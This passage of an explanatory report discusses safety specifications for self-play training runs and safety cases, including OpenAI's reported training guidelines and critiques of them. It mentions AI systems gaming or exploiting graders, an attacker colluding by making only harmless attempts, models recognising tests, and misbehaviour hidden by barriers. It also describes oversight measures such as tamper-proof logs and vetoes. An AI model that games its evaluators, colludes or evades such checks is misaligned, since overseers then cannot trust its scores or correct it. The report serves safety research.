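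| Prohibition | Holds if enforcement holds | Holds if enforcement holds | Holds if enforcement holds | Holds unless the enforcer also adapts |
| Strict archive | Blocks candidates that fail a stored test | Prevents loss on stored tests | Limits decline on stored tests | Weak if the stored tests are easy |
| New adversary | Tests only the frozen candidate | Detects a lost defence if it finds the gap | Detects decline if it can learn | Detects weaknesses that familiar opponents spare |
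| Conditions on the run | Can stop repetition | Weak unless old tests must stay in use | Can stop the run when scores become equal | Can block some causes |

The entries for prohibitions describe the rule, which keeps its meaning even though the run may cycle or forget. External enforcement is especially important during disengagement, when scores no longer distinguish between candidates. If a candidate avoids a forbidden action only because the action used to lower its score, random mutation can then remove that restraint, but an external barrier would still block the action.

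A strict archive can help during disengagement because it does not depend on the current opponents. When every defence scores 1 against them, the archive still rejects any defence that can no longer stop a stored attack. It protects much less against collusion. If the attacker makes only harmless attempts, the archive fills with them, and stopping them all is weak evidence that a defence is safe.

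An untrained adversary that loses every game can become disengaged because it has no successful moves to learn from. Its failure might then reflect a poor training method instead of a strong defence. This is why the adversary trained to beat KataGo started against an early version of the program.

A specification can remove some causes of collusion by setting conditions for the run, such as fresh human labels for the judge or separate models for attack and defence.

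### The dispute over open-ended search

Most of these specifications assume that somebody can describe the danger before the run. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argued in 2020 that open-ended search makes this difficult because control and creativity are in tension. Such search is valuable because it produces things its designers did not expect, but this unpredictability also makes its products hard to control. Ecoffet and colleagues treated the tension as a research problem and hoped for algorithms that would be creative, useful and safe.

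Sheth, Wehner and colleagues took a firmer position in 2025, arguing that safety is essential to responsible open-ended systems and must come before deployment. The earlier paper also takes the danger seriously and differs mainly in emphasis, setting out questions for research rather than a requirement for developers.

How much a safety rule limits a search's creativity depends partly on when the rule applies. Suppose an unrestricted search produces 50 useful designs. Five of them break the rule, and 20 of the other 45 descend from those five. Applying the rule only at the end eliminates five designs, but applying it throughout could eliminate 25, because the search might never find the 20 descendants another way. This favours screening finished designs when testing a bad one is harmless. When a test can injure someone or release a working attack, the rule has to apply from the start.

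In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and distinguish *bounded self-refinement*, where a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, where the standard of improvement can also change. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind, so a strict requirement for open-ended systems would affect little of the published research. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can see only what companies choose to publish.

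Chen and colleagues also find that demonstrated self-improvement tends to be strongest where evaluation is most reliable. They rank formal proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators and a model's assessment of itself as the least. This suggests that outside control can support progress as well as restrict it. But the pattern comes largely from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where correct answers are easy to recognise, so it does not show how much control would hinder a search for things that nobody yet knows how to judge. Chen and colleagues note that their classification takes the objective as given, so they do not assess whether it is still the right one.

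### Safety cases for training runs

A *safety case* can combine several of these specifications. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar definition that also covers training. Replacing the opponents or the grader changes the context in which the developer made the argument. If the safety case named the evaluator and the conditions under which its evidence held, the developer would know when to revise it.

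OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities make AI harder to analyse with the rigour expected in aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should review the training data, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and use saved copies of models from the training run to attack the sandbox. They should also track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that any one of several senior managers should be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody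 acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

The guidelines address changing evaluators only in part. They recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit the tests, and hiding models' reasoning from automated graders. According to IT之家, they also say developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade answers, so that they can undo its influence on later models. None of the accounts by The Indian Express, IT之家 and thezvi mentions a rule for rechecking earlier safety results whenever a grader or opponent changes.

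Such a rule would matter because adjusting a grader changes the evaluator. Suppose the old grader flags 20 of 1,000 stored answers as harmful and the adjusted one flags 60 of the same answers. The rise from 2 to 6 per cent comes entirely from the grader. If a newer model then has a rate of 4 per cent on the same requests under the adjusted grader, it has improved on the older model's 6 per cent, but a record that ignored the change of grader would show the rate doubling from 2 to 4 per cent. The guidelines list *backtesting* among the ways to measure alignment, and it could include this kind of comparison.

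Thezvi thinks the guidelines are a large improvement on current practice but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Among other criticisms, he argues that an attempted violation should count as an incident even if a barrier stops it or the model gives up. This would be especially useful during training, because a barrier can hide a growing tendency to misbehave until the barrier fails. He would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff.

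All the reviewers named in the guidelines work for the developer. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues warn in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case that a developer writes about its own system. Their external review of DeepMind’s safety case found new concerns that materially affected the case’s scope. An outside reviewer could likewise question whether evidence collected under one grader still applies under the next.

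OpenAI has since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. The Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the thresholds would rely partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with an average surprisal of 3 bits per word has a perplexity of 2³ = 8, meaning it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity on a fixed collection of text does not depend on opponents or judges, so a threshold based on it avoids the main problem with a limit on a training score.

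But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code. A self-play run could teach a model to reason much better while barely changing its perplexity, and so would not trigger the requirement for stronger safeguards unless the other evaluations detected the improvement.
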